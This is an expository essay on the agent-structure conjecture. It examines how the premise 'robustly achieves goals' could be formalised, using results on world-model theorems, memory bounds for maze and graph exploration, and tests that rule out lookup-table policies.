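# What "robustly achieves goals" must mean before behaviour can reveal an agent's internal structure

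## The conjecture and the parts of its premise

An agent-structure conjecture is the claim that a system that reaches its goals in many different situations probably contains a model of the world, a way of finding plans, and some record of what it is meant to bring about. The claim belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Scott Garrabrant raised it in a short 2019 post, asking "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" Dovetail, a research group working on the problem, still calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" on its wiki page *Agent structure problem*.

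Behaviour here means a mathematical function, a set of input-output pairs, and structure means the mechanism that produces the pairs. Different structures can easily produce the same behaviour. *Behavior versus structure*, another page of Dovetail's wiki, gives the examples of x + x and 2x, which are one function computed in two ways, and of quicksort and bubblesort, which put a list into the same order by different steps. Infinitely many programs compute any given computable function, so behaviour alone never singles out one of them. For the conjecture to hold, all or nearly all of the programs that perform well would have to share some feature.

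Dovetail is interested in the conjecture because of AI safety. A system's internal mechanism determines how it will behave on untested inputs, which can't be settled by observing its behaviour on tested ones. If the conjecture is true, a system's performance score sets a minimum for how agent-like its internal structure is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects those systems to be less dangerous.

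Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, made the question more definite. He started from Thomas Kwa's summary of Wentworth's research aim. Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof or disproof. The premise is that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of their possible states. The hoped-for conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size or optimising power grows. A later edit added that the system must steer "robustly", which Kwa's summary had left out, and most of the difficulty is in defining that word.

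### Altair's loose formalism

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, set out the objects that a theorem would need. At each time step, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment moves to a new state in response. A policy is a rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. Altair uses "agent" only for a policy that has a world model, a planning module and a representation of values, so calling something a policy implies nothing about its internal structure.

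There is a class of environments and a class of policies, and every policy runs in every environment. A function perf(π, t) then gives one real number for how well policy π has done by time t across the whole environment class. Next comes a filter, which keeps the policies that score at least r and whose description is at most n symbols long:

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}

The length limit is there to keep out giant lookup tables. A last function, struct(π), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much agent structure a policy has, with 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a table. Altair also replaces the score r by δ, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal. What he would like to find is a function ε such that every policy that survives the filter satisfies

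struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

The conjecture is trivially true if ε is 1 everywhere. It is informative only if ε shrinks as the policies run for longer and the gap to ideal performance closes. Someone could then use a trained model's size, running time and score to work out the minimum amount of agent structure it must have.

Altair says that none of this is a conjecture yet. Most of the objects have no definition, only a type signature, which states what kind of thing a function takes in and gives out. For example, perf turns a policy and a time into a number, but its type signature doesn't specify which performances deserve high numbers. Altair is also unsure which theorem to hope for. Perhaps policies that beat the average have at least some agent structure, or perhaps only the optimal policy is an agent. Agent structure might be formally undecidable. Or well-performing policies might contain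 a model of their particular environment, a possibility that later theorems have pursued.

### A robot, a machine and an engineer

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines several of the missing objects and gives a small example. A maintenance robot faces a faulty machine. It can repair the machine itself, which takes a fixed sequence of actions that must each have the right outcome, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. The numbers below are illustrative.

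The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what condition the machine is in), a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It has no reward. Suppose the repair takes three actions, and each has the right outcome with probability 0.9.

A goal is a condition that some state, or some action in some state, must come about now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. The repair is a sequence of three sub-goals, so its goal depth is 3. Reporting to the engineer is a single sub-goal. The robot's whole task is the either-or goal of completing the repair or reporting to the engineer.

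Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best possible policy would achieve on the same task. Suppose the robot only has time either to attempt the repair or to search for an engineer. The search succeeds with probability 0.6 and the repair with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the best achievable probability is 0.729. Richens and colleagues measure regret with a failure rate δ, which requires the policy's probability of success to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. With δ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.656, and only a robot that attempts the repair meets it. With δ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.583, and either choice meets it.

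A world model is any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. For example, a table that gives each repair step a probability of 0.88 is off by 0.02. The definition doesn't specify where such a table would be or whether the robot ever uses it.

### Two kinds of structural conclusion

Someone who sees the robot head for the machine, and knows that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.1, can infer that the repair is at least 0.9 times as likely to succeed as the search for an engineer. If the search works 60% of the time, the repair must work at least 54% of the time. If the repair has three equally reliable steps, each must succeed with probability 0.81 or more. The observer has learned about the environment from the robot's behaviour. This is the first kind of structural conclusion, which Richens and colleagues prove for policies competent at a large enough family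 of goals.

The conjecture requires the information recovered from a policy to be true of the actual environment, so it differs from the claim that one can describe a policy as if it had beliefs. Representation theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, fit beliefs and a utility function to choices that satisfy certain axioms of rationality. As Richens and colleagues point out, one may be able to fit both to a policy that picks actions at random and has learned nothing.

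The second kind of conclusion, which is the kind Wentworth wants, concerns the parts of an implementation. His search process is a component that takes problems from a fairly broad range and returns plans, and his world model is one that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Apart from random noise, each must interact with the rest of the system only through those inputs and outputs. He gives "no credit" to results that establish only equivalent behaviour.

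*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example of how wide the gap between the two can be. Five positions lie in a row, and a policy can press left or right. Pressing left works with probability p_L and pressing right with probability p_R; a press that fails changes nothing. A successful outward press at either end leads straight back to the middle. The goal, starting from the middle, is to reach one of the ends and be back in the middle exactly one step later. The rule "always press left" achieves this with probability p_L, "always press right" achieves it with probability p_R, and one of these two rules is optimal. So if "always press left" is optimal, p_L is at least as large as p_R. This rule has a single output, no memory and no components, yet it carries a true fact about its environment because someone, or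 some training process, chose it over "always press right".

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) quantify this kind of content in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Given a uniform prior over environments with n states and m actions, a memoryless deterministic policy that is optimal for one reward function carries n log m bits about its environment. With five states and two actions, the policy carries 5 bits about an environment that takes 40 independent probabilities to describe. They explicitly make no claim about the form or implementation of a world model.

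Claims about an agent's parts face an obstacle that claims about its information avoid, because systems with different parts may behave the same way. A commenter on Wentworth's post described how to blend a system's separate modelling and planning. The blended system begins with some plan, samples a batch of world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, nudges the plan in the direction each model recommends in proportion to its score, and repeats. In the limit it should arrive at the same plan as the original system, yet it never stores an overall picture of the world. It still samples and scores models, so it is evidence against the need for a single stored model, but not against the need for modelling. It also needs more computation, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning apart. That proof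 would need a premise that limits computation as well as requiring good performance.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues falls short of Wentworth's terms in two ways. Its conclusion is about information rather than internal structure, and it assumes a fully observed environment, while Wentworth rules out frameworks with no hidden state as too poor to represent the everyday world. These are not defects in the theorem, because it answers a different question.

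### The premise as a template

Whichever conclusion is wanted, the premise has the same outline. It can be written as one sentence with five blanks:

> The policy meets *this standard of success* for *these goals* in *these environments*, *in every case or on average*, when it is told *this much* and must learn the rest.

The word "robustly" in "robustly achieves goals" could mean success in many environments, success on many goals, a small shortfall, success in the worst case, or success without advance information. The phrase doesn't specify which of these five it requires, and a policy can have any one of them without the others. The table compares three ways of specifying them.

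| Blank | Altair | Richens and colleagues | Harwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | A varied class with one shared set of states; otherwise open | One controlled Markov process, fully observed | One controlled Markov process, fully observed |
| Goals | Open; a utility function over environment states is the natural candidate | All either-or combinations of sequences up to a given depth | One reward function over states |
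| Standard of success | Within δ of ideal performance | At least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability | Exactly optimal |
| Aggregation | One number for the whole class, perhaps an expectation | Every goal must meet the standard | None needed |
| Told or must learn | Receives observations; must infer which environment it is in | Receives the goal and the history of states; how it became competent does not matter | Receives the current state; the rule is already fitted to the environment |

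*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) changes one part of the premise, replacing success on every goal with low average regret over a distribution of tasks. It still proves that the transition probabilities can be approximately recovered in fully observed settings.

The template leaves out restrictions on the policies, such as a maximum description length or a ban on randomising. These restrictions limit which policies are considered without changing how well a policy must perform, but they matter too. Richens and colleagues consider deterministic policies and allow any failure rate below 1. When Cifuentes includes randomised policies, his version of the theorem requires a failure rate below one half.

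### Two tests for any filling

At least one policy must satisfy the premise. Otherwise the claim that every policy meeting the premise contains a world model is vacuously true, and so is the claim that none does. For example, requiring the robot to succeed three times in four excludes every policy, because the best one succeeds with probability 0.729. Altair requires the description limit n to be at least the length of some policy that is an agent, because if the limit is too short, no policy that fits within it performs well. He also measures the gap from ideal performance instead of requiring a score that rises without end. With two possible actions per step, there are only 2^t action sequences by time t, so such a requirement would eventually leave the filtered set empty.

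A relative standard does not entirely remove the danger. Suppose two buildings look alike, but the engineer is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and a robot may open only one door. A policy that is told which building it is in always succeeds, but one that is not told can guarantee success only half the time in both. If policies are measured against the informed one, no uninformed policy can keep its failure rate below one half in each building, so a theorem that requires this of uninformed policies would apply to none of them.

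The other test is that policies without the structure in question must fail. Altair's example of a class that fails this test is mazes without loops, where "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit. The row of five positions is a starker example. If the goal is to visit the middle eventually, "always press left" succeeds with certainty from every starting position, for any nonzero p_L and p_R. Because the rule works perfectly in every environment of that shape, we can't infer from it which one the agent is in, so neither kind of conclusion follows.

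Commenters on Wentworth's post proposed physical cases that involve no world model or planning: a nuclear bomb reliably transforms distant objects, a pathogen steers a whole population towards coughing, and a computer with an automated exploit takes over machines across the internet. The replies in effect amend the premise. The bomb does the same thing wherever it is, so perhaps the actions must be specific to the starting situation. The exploit works only until someone patches the vulnerability, and the pathogen only until immune systems adapt, so the environment class should include worlds that respond to what the system does.

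Which policies the premise should exclude depends on the conjecture's conclusion. A lookup table that copies every output of a competent policy has none of Wentworth's components, so it refutes any claim that a competent policy must contain those parts. It doesn't refute a claim about information, because an observer can learn from the table whatever they could have learned from the original policy's outputs.

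A filling that fails either test is a bad one, and its failure may not refute the conjecture. For this reason, Wentworth sets a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof may use any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to cover all such frameworks. He expects some people to model environments as arbitrary programs and then invoke Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. This argument would not persuade him, because real environments are not arbitrary programs.

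## Which environments the policy must handle

In the loop-free mazes of Altair's example, every wall is connected to the outer wall, so a robot that keeps its left hand on the wall eventually walks down every corridor and reaches the exit. If the passages at each junction are numbered clockwise from 0, the robot's entire program fits in one line. After arriving by passage i, it leaves by passage i + 1, going back to 0 after the last one. A maze without loops is a tree, meaning exactly one route connects any two junctions. This rule explores every tree without any memory, as Cohen, Fraigniaud and colleagues note in *Label-Guided Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton*.

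Wall-following uses no model and no planner, yet it solves every maze in the class, so solving them all doesn't show that an agent has either. The obvious remedy is to add harder mazes until wall-following fails.

### Adding loops

The wall-following rule still works in a maze with loops if the entrance and exit are both on the outer wall, because following that wall leads from one to the other. The rule fails when the robot starts beside a wall that is detached from the rest. For example, a robot with its hand on a free-standing pillar in the middle of a hall walks round the pillar forever.

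The Pledge algorithm uses a compass and a counter to get the robot off the pillar. The robot walks in a preferred direction until it meets an obstacle, then follows the wall, adding up the angles it turns through, with clockwise turns as positive and anticlockwise turns as negative. It leaves the wall only when it faces the preferred direction again and the total is zero. If it checked only the direction, it would leave the wall too early inside a G-shaped obstacle and be caught again. The algorithm gets a robot out of any finite two-dimensional maze from any starting point, but it can't reliably find a goal inside the maze.

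Trémaux's algorithm handles interior goals as well. The robot marks the entrance of a passage each time it goes through. If a new passage brings it to a junction that already has marks, it turns back, treating the loop as a dead end. Otherwise it takes an entrance with the fewest marks. This 19th-century method is an early form of depth-first search, which follows a route as far as it goes and then backs up to the last untried branch.

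Each wider class of environments has required the robot to keep some record of where it has been, either in a counter or on the floor. Computer scientists have proved that some such record is necessary.

### How much memory exploration takes

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, and its next state and move depend only on its current state and what it senses. Lothar Budach showed in 1978 that no finite automaton can search every labyrinth, meaning a chessboard with some squares blocked and the compass directions known. *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (2023) describes the result as showing that no finite automaton can find its way out of every two-dimensional maze. So no fixed limit on Pledge's counter would be high enough for all mazes.

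If policies must be finite automata, none meets the premise "explores every maze". A more useful theorem limits the size of the environments and states how much memory a policy needs to handle them.

Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2004), in *Graph Exploration By A Finite Automaton*, studied a robot that has to traverse every edge of an unknown graph. The nodes have no names, and the edges are numbered separately at each node, so an edge can have different numbers at its two ends. The paper proves that for any robot with K states, there is a planar graph (one that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing) with at most K + 1 nodes that the robot fails to explore. A robot with a million states, or about 20 bits of memory, therefore fails on some planar graph of at most 1,000,001 nodes.

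*Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc, 2007) gives a short proof for the case of one state. A robot with one state follows a fixed rule that maps the port it enters by to the port it leaves by. Take four nodes, A, B, C and D, each joined to the other three, and suppose the rule is the wall-follower's "i + 1". Number the ports so that port 1 of A leads to port 0 of B, port 1 of B to port 0 of C, and port 1 of C to port 0 of A. A robot that enters A by port 0 leaves by port 1 and enters B by port 0, so it goes round the triangle forever without visiting D. The same construction works for any rule that changes at least one port number, on any graph with a cycle that misses a node. A rule that changes none sends the robot back and forth along a single edge.

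For a robot with K states, Fraigniaud and colleagues construct a graph in which every node has the same number of edges and each edge has the same port number at both ends. The robot learns nothing new on arriving at a node, because it always enters by the port number it just left by. Its next state therefore depends only on its present state, so within K moves it repeats a state, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of ports. Taking the same port twice in a row returns the robot to where it was, so those two moves cancel. If all the moves in the repeating sequence cancel, the robot never leaves a small neighbourhood. If some remain, they construct the graph so that the remaining path closes into a ring, and the robot circles it.

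Their other result concerns graphs of diameter D, the largest number of steps between any two nodes, and maximum degree d, the largest number of edges at a node. The memory required is Θ(D log d) bits, which means that it is proportional to D log d up to constant factors. The upper limit comes from depth-first search: the robot stores the list of ports that leads back to its starting point. The lower limit comes from a more compact trap, whose diameter is at most 4 log(K) + 2, with the logarithm taken to base d − 1. To escape all such traps of diameter up to D, a robot needs more than

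(D − 2)/4 × log₂(d − 1)

bits. With D = 42 and d = 5, that is 20 bits. A depth-first search to depth 43 needs about 100 bits for its list.

If we know that a deterministic robot explores every graph in a given class, we can calculate the minimum memory it must have, and so infer something about its structure from its behaviour. For robots with very few states, Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc show what each extra state adds. Among graphs with the same number of edges at every node, one state is enough for rings and for graphs of one or two nodes. Two states also cover graphs in which every node is joined to every other, because the robot can visit each neighbour in turn, returning to its starting node after each visit. A third state adds at least one more graph, and they conjecture that every additional state does too.

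### Memory without a map

Showing that an agent has memory is much weaker than showing that it has a world model. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration* (2018) reports that exploring every graph with n unnamed nodes requires memory proportional to log n, and that this much is enough, using a deterministic algorithm found by Omer Reingold. For a graph of a million nodes, log n is about 20 bits. A map of an arbitrary graph of that size takes millions of bits, so a robot using Reingold's algorithm can't be storing a map when the graph is large.

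Depth-first search can succeed without a map because the premise requires only that the robot eventually reach every node. In a graph whose nodes have no names, the robot can't recognise a node it has already visited, so it tries every sequence of ports up to the required length. With five ports at each node and a depth of 43, there are about 10³⁰ sequences. A time limit would exclude this policy and might force the robot to store more about the graph.

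The robot needs even less memory if it has pebbles, which are markers it can drop and pick up. *Graph Exploration by Automata* (Ilcinkas, 2004) reports that Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen found a finite automaton that searches every labyrinth with two pebbles, and that Frank Hoffmann showed one pebble is not enough. *Algorithms for maze searching*, a planning textbook's page on Blum and Kozen's method, notes that the robot always finds what it is looking for but at the end "does not even have a map". The page describes Blum and Kozen as the planner. They did the planning once, for every labyrinth, and the robot carries out the result. Handling a diverse class of environments can therefore take ingenuity from the policy's designer even if the policy itself does no planning.

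General graphs have no compass, so their port numbers have no consistent meaning. Rollik proved in 1980 that no finite automaton with any finite number of pebbles can explore all such graphs, even if they are limited to planar graphs with three edges at every node.

A robot needs little or no memory of its own when the environment can hold enough information. In the rotor-router method, each node has a pointer to one of its ports; the robot leaves by that port and the pointer moves on to the next. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (2021) notes that this explores any graph with no memory in the robot and only enough at each node to number its ports. Cohen and colleagues instead colour the nodes in advance. With three colours, a robot with fewer than 25 states explores any graph and stops when it has finished, and its total number of edge crossings is at most 20 times the number of edges.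 The colours repeat with distance from a chosen root, so the robot can tell whether a neighbour is nearer the root or farther from it. Both methods keep information needed for exploration in the environment, so a search inside the policy would miss it.

The lower bounds also assume that the robot is deterministic. A robot that picks a passage at random at every junction will visit the whole of any finite connected maze with probability 1 without memory, though it may take a very long time. Success in a wide class of environments therefore implies memory only if the agent cannot substitute for memory by writing on the environment, reading labels that someone else has put there, or moving at random.

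### Conditions on a single environment

The exploring robots have to succeed in every graph of a class without being told which one they are in. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the policy has to succeed in only one environment, and the class is the set of environments an observer considers possible before examining the policy. If the class had only one member, the observer would already know the transition probabilities and could learn nothing about them from the policy. The theorem allows any finite, stationary, communicating controlled Markov process with at least two actions, and the same procedure recovers the transition probabilities in all of them.

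The environment must offer at least two actions. A train whose only action is "go forward" has only one possible policy, so that policy is optimal for every goal, whatever the probability of stalling at each station. We therefore can't infer those probabilities from the train's competence. The formula of Harwood and colleagues gives the same result, since n log m is zero when m = 1.

"Communicating" means that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. Suppose a robot faces two buttons, and pressing either one ends the episode for good, in a state of success or failure. Button A succeeds with probability p and button B with probability q. An optimal policy's choices show whether p is greater than q. Either-or goals such as "press A and succeed, or press B and fail" also allow a comparison of p with 1 − q. But the values p = 0.9, q = 0.45 and p = 0.8, q = 0.4 produce the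 same optimal choice for every goal that the robot could be given, so an observer can't tell them apart. The ordering of the probabilities survives and their size is lost. If the robot could return to the buttons, longer goals would distinguish the two cases by requiring repeated presses. Rooms that the robot can never enter are worse still, because their transition probabilities have no effect on any goal. (For a policy that is still learning, irreversible steps bring the further problem that one mistake may be final.)

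In a finite communicating environment, a robot can return to any state any number of times with probability 1, so a long goal can test one transition many times. This can fail in an infinite environment, even if every state is reachable from every other. For example, a robot might move along a corridor that starts at cell 0 and never ends. Walking moves it one cell outward with probability 2/3, and running does so with probability 3/4; otherwise it moves one cell inward. From cell 0 it always goes to cell 1. Every cell is reachable from every other, but a robot in cell 1 gets back to cell 0 with probability at most 1/2, so the probability of ten returns in a row is below one in a thousand. The policy's choice on a long goal may then depend as much on the odds of returning as on the transition being tested, and the guaranteed limit on the error no longer follows.

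Stationarity means that the transition probabilities don't change over time. If a door opens with probability 0.9 on odd steps and 0.1 on even steps, no single number is the probability that it opens, and a model that gave 0.5 would be wrong at every step. Adding "odd" or "even" to the state restores stationarity but doubles the number of states. This doesn't work for a door whose probability drifts forever without repeating, because the state would have to include the full time. The environment would then be infinite, and it would not be communicating either, since no action can return the agent to an earlier time.

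### When the best policy must change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) returns to a class of several environments. A decision maker observes some variables, makes a single choice, and receives a utility that depends on its choice and the environment. The environments differ by interventions, which are outside changes to particular variables. The decision maker is told which intervention has occurred and must choose well after each one. The theorem uses its policies to recover the causal relations among the variables that influence utility.

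Richens and Everitt require domain dependence, meaning that at least two possible distributions of the environment's variables must have different optimal policies. Suppose a driver chooses between a dirt track and a main road, and rain makes the track muddy. The track takes 20 minutes when dry, and the road always takes 25. If mud adds only 2 minutes, the track is always faster, so a perfect driver's choices carry no information about how often it is muddy or whether rain causes mud. If mud adds 20 minutes, the road becomes the better choice once the probability of mud exceeds one quarter, so the driver has to respond to anything that moves the probability across that threshold. We can conclude that the driver must have learned about rain and mud only in this second case.

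Loop-free mazes fail the same test, because the wall-follower succeeds in all of them. Graphs of a given diameter also fail it if depth-first search counts as a single policy. These failures are not a contradiction, because domain dependence is a condition for decision makers that are told what has changed. A policy that has to detect the change itself can use the same rule everywhere while its memory differs between environments.

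The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect utility by changing the environment. The driver's choice of route meets this condition because it doesn't cause the mud. Richens and Everitt point out that the assumption excludes Markov decision processes in which actions change the state, so the theorem doesn't cover the maintenance robot.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. Richens and Everitt give an exception in which a variable X sets the spread of another variable Y but leaves its average at zero. Utility is D + Y, where D is the decision. Changing X never changes the average utility of any decision, so the link from X to Y can't be inferred from any policy. This example also violates domain dependence, since the largest D is best whatever happens to Y. Adding an independent variable Z and making utility D × Z + Y satisfies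 domain dependence, because the best decision then depends on whether Z is positive or negative on average. Nothing about X or Y can be inferred from the policy in this version either.

Such exceptions have measure zero, so an environment with randomly drawn parameters would almost never be one of them. But task designers don't draw parameters at random. They often write a utility as a sum of separate terms, and when the decision doesn't influence one of those terms, the agent can perform well without knowing what causes that term.

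## Ruling out lookup tables

A well-chosen class of environments can exclude a simple rule such as wall-following, but it can't exclude a lookup table if the policy has only finitely many possible inputs. Running any competent deterministic policy on every input it could receive and recording its actions produces a table that satisfies every behavioural premise the original satisfies. The table consists only of a list and a procedure for finding the right row. Whatever worked out the entries may well have been an agent, but it isn't part of the table.

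Good performance on a finite set of inputs therefore can't show how a policy is implemented unless the policy's size is limited. Without that limit, we need an endless supply of new situations.

### How large a table gets

In the setting of *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, the environment emits one of two observations at each step, and a complete table has a row for every sequence of observations. Past actions need no extra rows because a deterministic policy's past actions follow from its past observations. A table covering t steps has 2 + 4 + … + 2^t = 2^(t+1) − 2 rows, which is 2,046 rows for 10 steps, about 2.1 million for 20, and about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ for 50. With two actions and the rows in a fixed order, each row takes one bit, so the 50-step table needs about 280 terabytes. If there are ten possible observations, the table passes 10²⁰ rows by step 20. A policy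 that also receives a goal needs a separate set of rows for each goal.

A lookup table needs far fewer rows if most sequences never occur. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy produces a single history, so t rows are enough for t steps. A class of 1,000 such environments needs at most 50,000 rows for 50 steps, which fit in a small file. The table grows exponentially only if the environments are varied or random enough for most sequences to occur.

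Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) describes a test based on the table's size. A black box contains a program of known length and answers questions correctly. If the length were unknown, no finite number of correct answers could show that the program isn't a table. But a table has to get longer to answer more questions correctly, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. Enough correct answers therefore rule out any table that would fit in the box.

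A table of N input-output pairs has 2N entries. Harwood allows the table to store each entry as a short codeword, provided that a reader can tell where one codeword stops and the next begins. In the most compact code, an entry that appears nᵢ times gets a codeword of log₂(2N/nᵢ) bits, so common entries get short codewords. The whole table then takes at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(2N/nᵢ)

bits, where the sum runs over the distinct entries. If no entry repeats, this comes to 2N log₂(2N). For example, suppose the box contains a program of 10,000 bits and answers 502 questions correctly, with all the questions and answers different. A table would need at least 10,011 bits, so the program isn't one. A real table would be longer still, because the bound leaves out the code that searches the table and decodes its entries.

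Policies are harder to test than most functions. Harwood points out that a table takes fewer bits when many inputs share an output, and he recommends asking questions with diverse answers. But a policy has only a few actions to choose from. If it has two and uses them equally often, the formula gives a table size of N(log₂(2N) + 2) bits for N situations. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters could hold such a table for about 500 million situations, so an observer would have to check more than that many to rule one out.

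The bound also depends on what counts as a table. Harwood requires a table to represent every input it covers. A commenter asked about a table that divides the input by the number of rows and uses the remainder to pick a row. Such a table stores no inputs but has an output for every input. The commenter thought it more robust to count distinct outputs, and Harwood agreed that this count limits the use of a table anywhere in a program. For a policy with two actions the count is two, so this limit excludes almost nothing.

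Many programs combine a lookup table with calculation. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by extracting the digit and looking it up in a table of ten squares. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because extracting the digit captures something non-trivial about the function. His test excludes only programs that treat every input separately. A program that passes might still compute the wrong function, if that function agrees with the right one on the tested inputs.

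### Capping the length

Altair's premise includes a similar test, a limit n on description length. Suppose n is a million bits, just enough to fit an agent. With two observations and two actions, the complete table fits for 18 steps, where it has 524,286 rows, but not for 19, where it has 1,048,574. Doubling the limit lets the table cover only one more step. A shorter program with the same behaviour may still fit, and Altair expects that "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy".

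The length limit does not rule out policies that are already short, such as the wall-follower's one-line program. It also allows partial tables. A table can cover the first 18 steps, then repeat a default action forever, and still be under a million bits. It will perform perfectly if only the early actions matter. Altair recognises that someone might choose a performance measure that a policy can max out by getting its first few actions right. A length limit is useful only with a measure that keeps depending on what the policy has recently observed.

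Altair's function ε(t, δ, n) bounds how far a surviving policy can be from full agent structure, given its running time t and its shortfall δ from ideal performance. Ideally, for every fixed n, ε would go to zero as t goes to infinity and δ goes to zero together. His formula instead sends δ to infinity, which would suit the raw score that δ replaced. He warns that a limit in several variables may not exist, because the value can depend on the path, and he offers alternatives that change one variable while holding the others fixed.

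These alternatives are different conjectures. If δ stays at 0.05 while t grows, a rule of thumb that always falls 5% short of the ideal is never excluded, so the conjecture is false unless that rule counts as fully agent-like. If t stays at 10 while δ shrinks, the rule is excluded but the table with 2,046 rows isn't, because its shortfall is zero. Letting t grow and δ shrink together excludes both.

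The order matters even more for t and n. Suppose we ask only whether the complete table fits within the description length n. For any fixed n, the table stops fitting once the running time t is large enough, but for any fixed t, it fits once n is large enough. If both grow together, the result depends on how fast n grows relative to t. The table eventually stops fitting if n = t³, but always fits if n = 2^(t+1). So the claim that sufficiently large networks trained on sufficiently long tasks must be agents is incomplete unless it specifies how network size grows with task length.

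Keeping n fixed also has a drawback. Fewer than 2^(n+1) programs have at most n bits, so their degrees of agent structure take only finitely many values. If each program's degree is constant over time, ε can reach zero only when every policy that remains in the limit has a degree of exactly 1. A theorem about policies gradually becoming more agent-like would need n to grow as well, but slowly enough to still exclude lookup tables.

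### Letting the environment grow

Altair also suggests a way to exclude tables without limiting their length. Any finite table may do badly in some larger class of environments because it has no rows for the new situations, whereas an agent might generalise to them. The size of the environment class could then be one of the variables in the limit.

Winter Cross, a mathematician, proved a theorem of this kind during Dovetail's research fellowship and published it as *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. The theorem uses a growing sequence of finite controlled Markov processes, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each containing all the states and transitions of the one before. The new states in each process form a layer around the old ones. A policy that starts in an old state can never reach the new layer, because that would require a transition the smaller process lacked.

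Each environment has a finite set of goals, which includes the goals of all the smaller ones. A policy's performance P_k(π) in environment E_k is the sum of its success probabilities over every pair of a starting state and a goal:

P_k(π) = Σ Pr(π achieves g from s), over all starting states s and goals g in E_k.

Because this is a sum, not an average, it can only rise or stay level as the environment grows. Cross defines robustness as how fast it rises. For the least robust policies, it stops rising at some environment size, and for the most robust, it grows as fast as the number of pairs. Cross uses the growth rate because a long enough table can come arbitrarily close to optimal in any finite environment, so no score in a single environment would rule out tables.

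A lookup-table policy has a finite list of inputs with their actions, plus one default action d for everything else. Each input includes the goal and the history, and the history includes the starting state, so only a finite set C of start-goal pairs appears anywhere in the list. From every other pair, the table takes action d at every step of the run. On those pairs it does exactly as well as the policy that always takes d. On the pairs in C it gains at most 1 each. Therefore

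P_k(table) ≤ |C| + P_k(always d),

where |C| is the number of pairs in C. This number stays the same while the environment grows, so a table can't be more robust than its own default action. Any policy that is more robust than every constant action isn't a table.

The argument so far concerns only behaviour and holds whatever the policy is made of. To reach a conclusion about structure, Cross assumes that the policy is a finite automaton. It reads a string that encodes the whole history and the goal, whereas the automata in mazes sense one junction at a time. Each state has an action, and the policy takes the action of the state the automaton is in when it finishes reading.

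If a policy isn't a table, no single action is the output for all but finitely many inputs. Since there are finitely many actions, at least two of them must each be the output for infinitely many inputs. Suppose the automaton has ten states. For each such action, some input that leads to it is longer than ten symbols, so the automaton must visit some state twice while reading it. The path between those visits is a cycle, which the automaton could repeat any number of times and still end at the same action. Cross concludes that the automaton contains at least two distinct cycles that lead to different actions.

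Every finite automaton has a cycle, including one that implements a lookup table. Once an input is longer than every string in the table, the automaton stays in a default state that leads back to itself. All of a table's cycles lead to its default action, but a robust policy also has a cycle that leads to another action, so it applies at least two actions to open-ended families of inputs.

"Two distinct cycles" is slightly too strong. Suppose an automaton has two states, one for "left" and one for "right", and switches state at every symbol. Strings of even length lead to "left" and strings of odd length to "right", so both actions have infinitely many inputs, but the automaton has only one loop. One of Cross's diagrams shows a loop of this kind. The argument guarantees only that the cycles end in states with different actions, which is why Cross calls them distinct.

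The theorem doesn't depend on the details of nesting. Cross notes that the same result holds for one finite environment with a growing set of goals and, with a slightly altered proof, for a sequence of unconnected environments. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack for memory.

### Forks and combination locks

Suppose each new layer adds a fork with a left room and a right room. Each fork has two goals, one for each room, and the agent achieves a goal by starting at the fork and being in that room one step later. No policy can achieve a goal from any other start, so those pairings add nothing to the sum. In an environment with 1,000 forks, a perfect policy scores 2,000 and "always go left" scores 1,000.

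In the theorem, one policy is more robust than another if its performance dominates in big-O terms, which ignore constant factors such as doubling the score. The scores of the perfect policy and "always go left" both grow in proportion to the number of forks, so the two policies count as equally robust and the theorem doesn't apply. Yet the perfect policy is not a lookup table, since it goes left on infinitely many inputs and right on infinitely many others.

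Cross's inequality can handle this case if we use it before discarding constant factors. It shows that a table's lead over its default action never exceeds |C|. So a policy whose lead over every constant action grows without limit can't be a table, and if it is a finite automaton, it must have the cycles. At the forks, the perfect policy's lead equals the number of forks. Even a policy that reaches every left room but only one right room in fifty has a steadily growing lead over both constant actions.

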